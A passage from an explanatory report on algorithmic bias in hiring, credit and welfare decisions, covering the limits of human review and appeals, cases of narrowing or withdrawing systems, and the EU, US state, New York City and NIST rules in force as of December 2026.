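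The difference probably comes from what the reviewer knows and has time to do. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and other records, while people in the experiment had a short description and a recommendation. A reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for disagreeing with it. Even a good reviewer sees one case at a time, and so may never notice that the system turns down women twice as often as men.

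Dobbe cites a further objection from Amba Kak and Ben Green, who say that a duty of human oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful systems. It also shifts the blame to front-line staff who have little control over the system. The driver killed in a Tesla in Florida in 2016 could override the car's automation at any time. Investigators found that the design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods, so being able to intervene was little help when a truck crossed the road.

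### Appeals

Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but few people make them. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found that in 2023 patients appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals private Medicare insurers gave when doctors asked for approval in advance. Insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. At those rates, if 1,000 people were wrongly refused, fewer than 100 would get the decision even partly reversed. People who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the refusals nobody appealed may have been wrong less often. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

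Appeals are especially weak against bias because the person appealing can't see how the system treated others. A rejected applicant can point out that the system misread a date, but can't show that it marks down graduates of women's colleges. The organisation can detect such a pattern, for example by recording who appeals and who wins. If one group wins unusually often, that is a sign that the system is wrong about that group.

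Dobbe argues that the Dutch childcare system lacked proper ways for people to contest its decisions. Appeals also take time, and a family that must repay a large sum while it waits may lose its home before it wins.

### Narrowing or withdrawing a system

An organisation can keep the useful part of a system and drop the rest. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because it had concluded that this added little to what it learned from their words. An organisation loses almost nothing by removing an input like that. A recruiter could similarly let a model recommend people for interview but not reject anybody.

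Organisations have to abandon some systems. In 2020, England's algorithm for awarding exam grades lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Four days after pupils received their results, the government restored the teachers' grades wherever they were higher. A court can also force an organisation to stop using a system. The Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch system for predicting welfare and tax fraud, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Dobbe quotes the court's finding that the legislation did not explain which facts could justify calling somebody a higher risk.

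Withdrawal ends the harm from the system, but whatever replaces it may have faults of its own, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did.

American employers also face a legal risk if they act too late. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was intentional discrimination against those who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that the ruling does not stop an employer from changing a model for future applicants after an audit. On that reading, it is much safer to test a system before using it to score current applicants.

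### The duties as they stand in December 2026

Discrimination law applies to a decision whether a person or a model made it. Other rules add specific duties for organisations that use automated systems.

| Rule | Status | Main duties for organisations using a system |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit | Follow the instructions, assign trained human overseers, monitor |
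| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Tell people about the system, explain bad outcomes, offer human review |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools, published summary, notice to candidates |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None |

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the companies that develop high-risk systems mainly responsible for the data. Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and they must look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Organisations that use these systems must ensure that any input data they control are suitable for the system's purpose. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the uses covered, which include recruitment, credit checks, the pricing of life and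 health insurance, education and law enforcement.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from December 2027 for those uses and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk rules. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

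The same regulation removed one obstacle to testing. DUO had no record of its students' origins, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Deployers may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. But the regulation states that this permission creates no obligation to test.

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American state law on algorithmic discrimination, which required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent it. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 order, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. He had made a similar complaint in his earlier order on "woke AI". A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced the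 law in May, before it had taken effect.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must tell people when a system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, a loan or housing. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. They can then ask for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill replaced an earlier Colorado law, and in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) EPIC regrets that it dropped the duty of care and the requirement for deployers to run risk-management programmes.

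The act's definition of that review addresses some of the weaknesses described above. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The act also makes the developer and the deployer each responsible for their own share of the fault, and cancels most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The act does not cover advertising, so it would not apply to software that shows a job advert mostly to men.

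Other states differ on whether a discriminatory effect is illegal without intent. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected traits. A Texas law that took effect the same month forbids AI built or used with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

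**New York City.** Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws with several years of results. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

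*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports how many employers published the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and those that consider themselves exempt do not have to publish anything.

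New York City has done little to find out whether companies comply with its law. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the right place. A law that depends on complaints is unlikely to work when applicants don't know how a tool rated them.

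The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the American standards institute NIST, covers much of what the laws leave out. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for a system, examine the setting in which they will use it, measure its risks and act on what they find. NIST's 2022 document on bias warns against looking only at data and models, because bias also comes from institutions and from the people who interpret a system's output. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

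Following the framework can still help a company legally. It would have counted in a company's favour under Colorado's 2024 law, but that law's replacement has no such provision. Texas offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI and find a violation through their own review.
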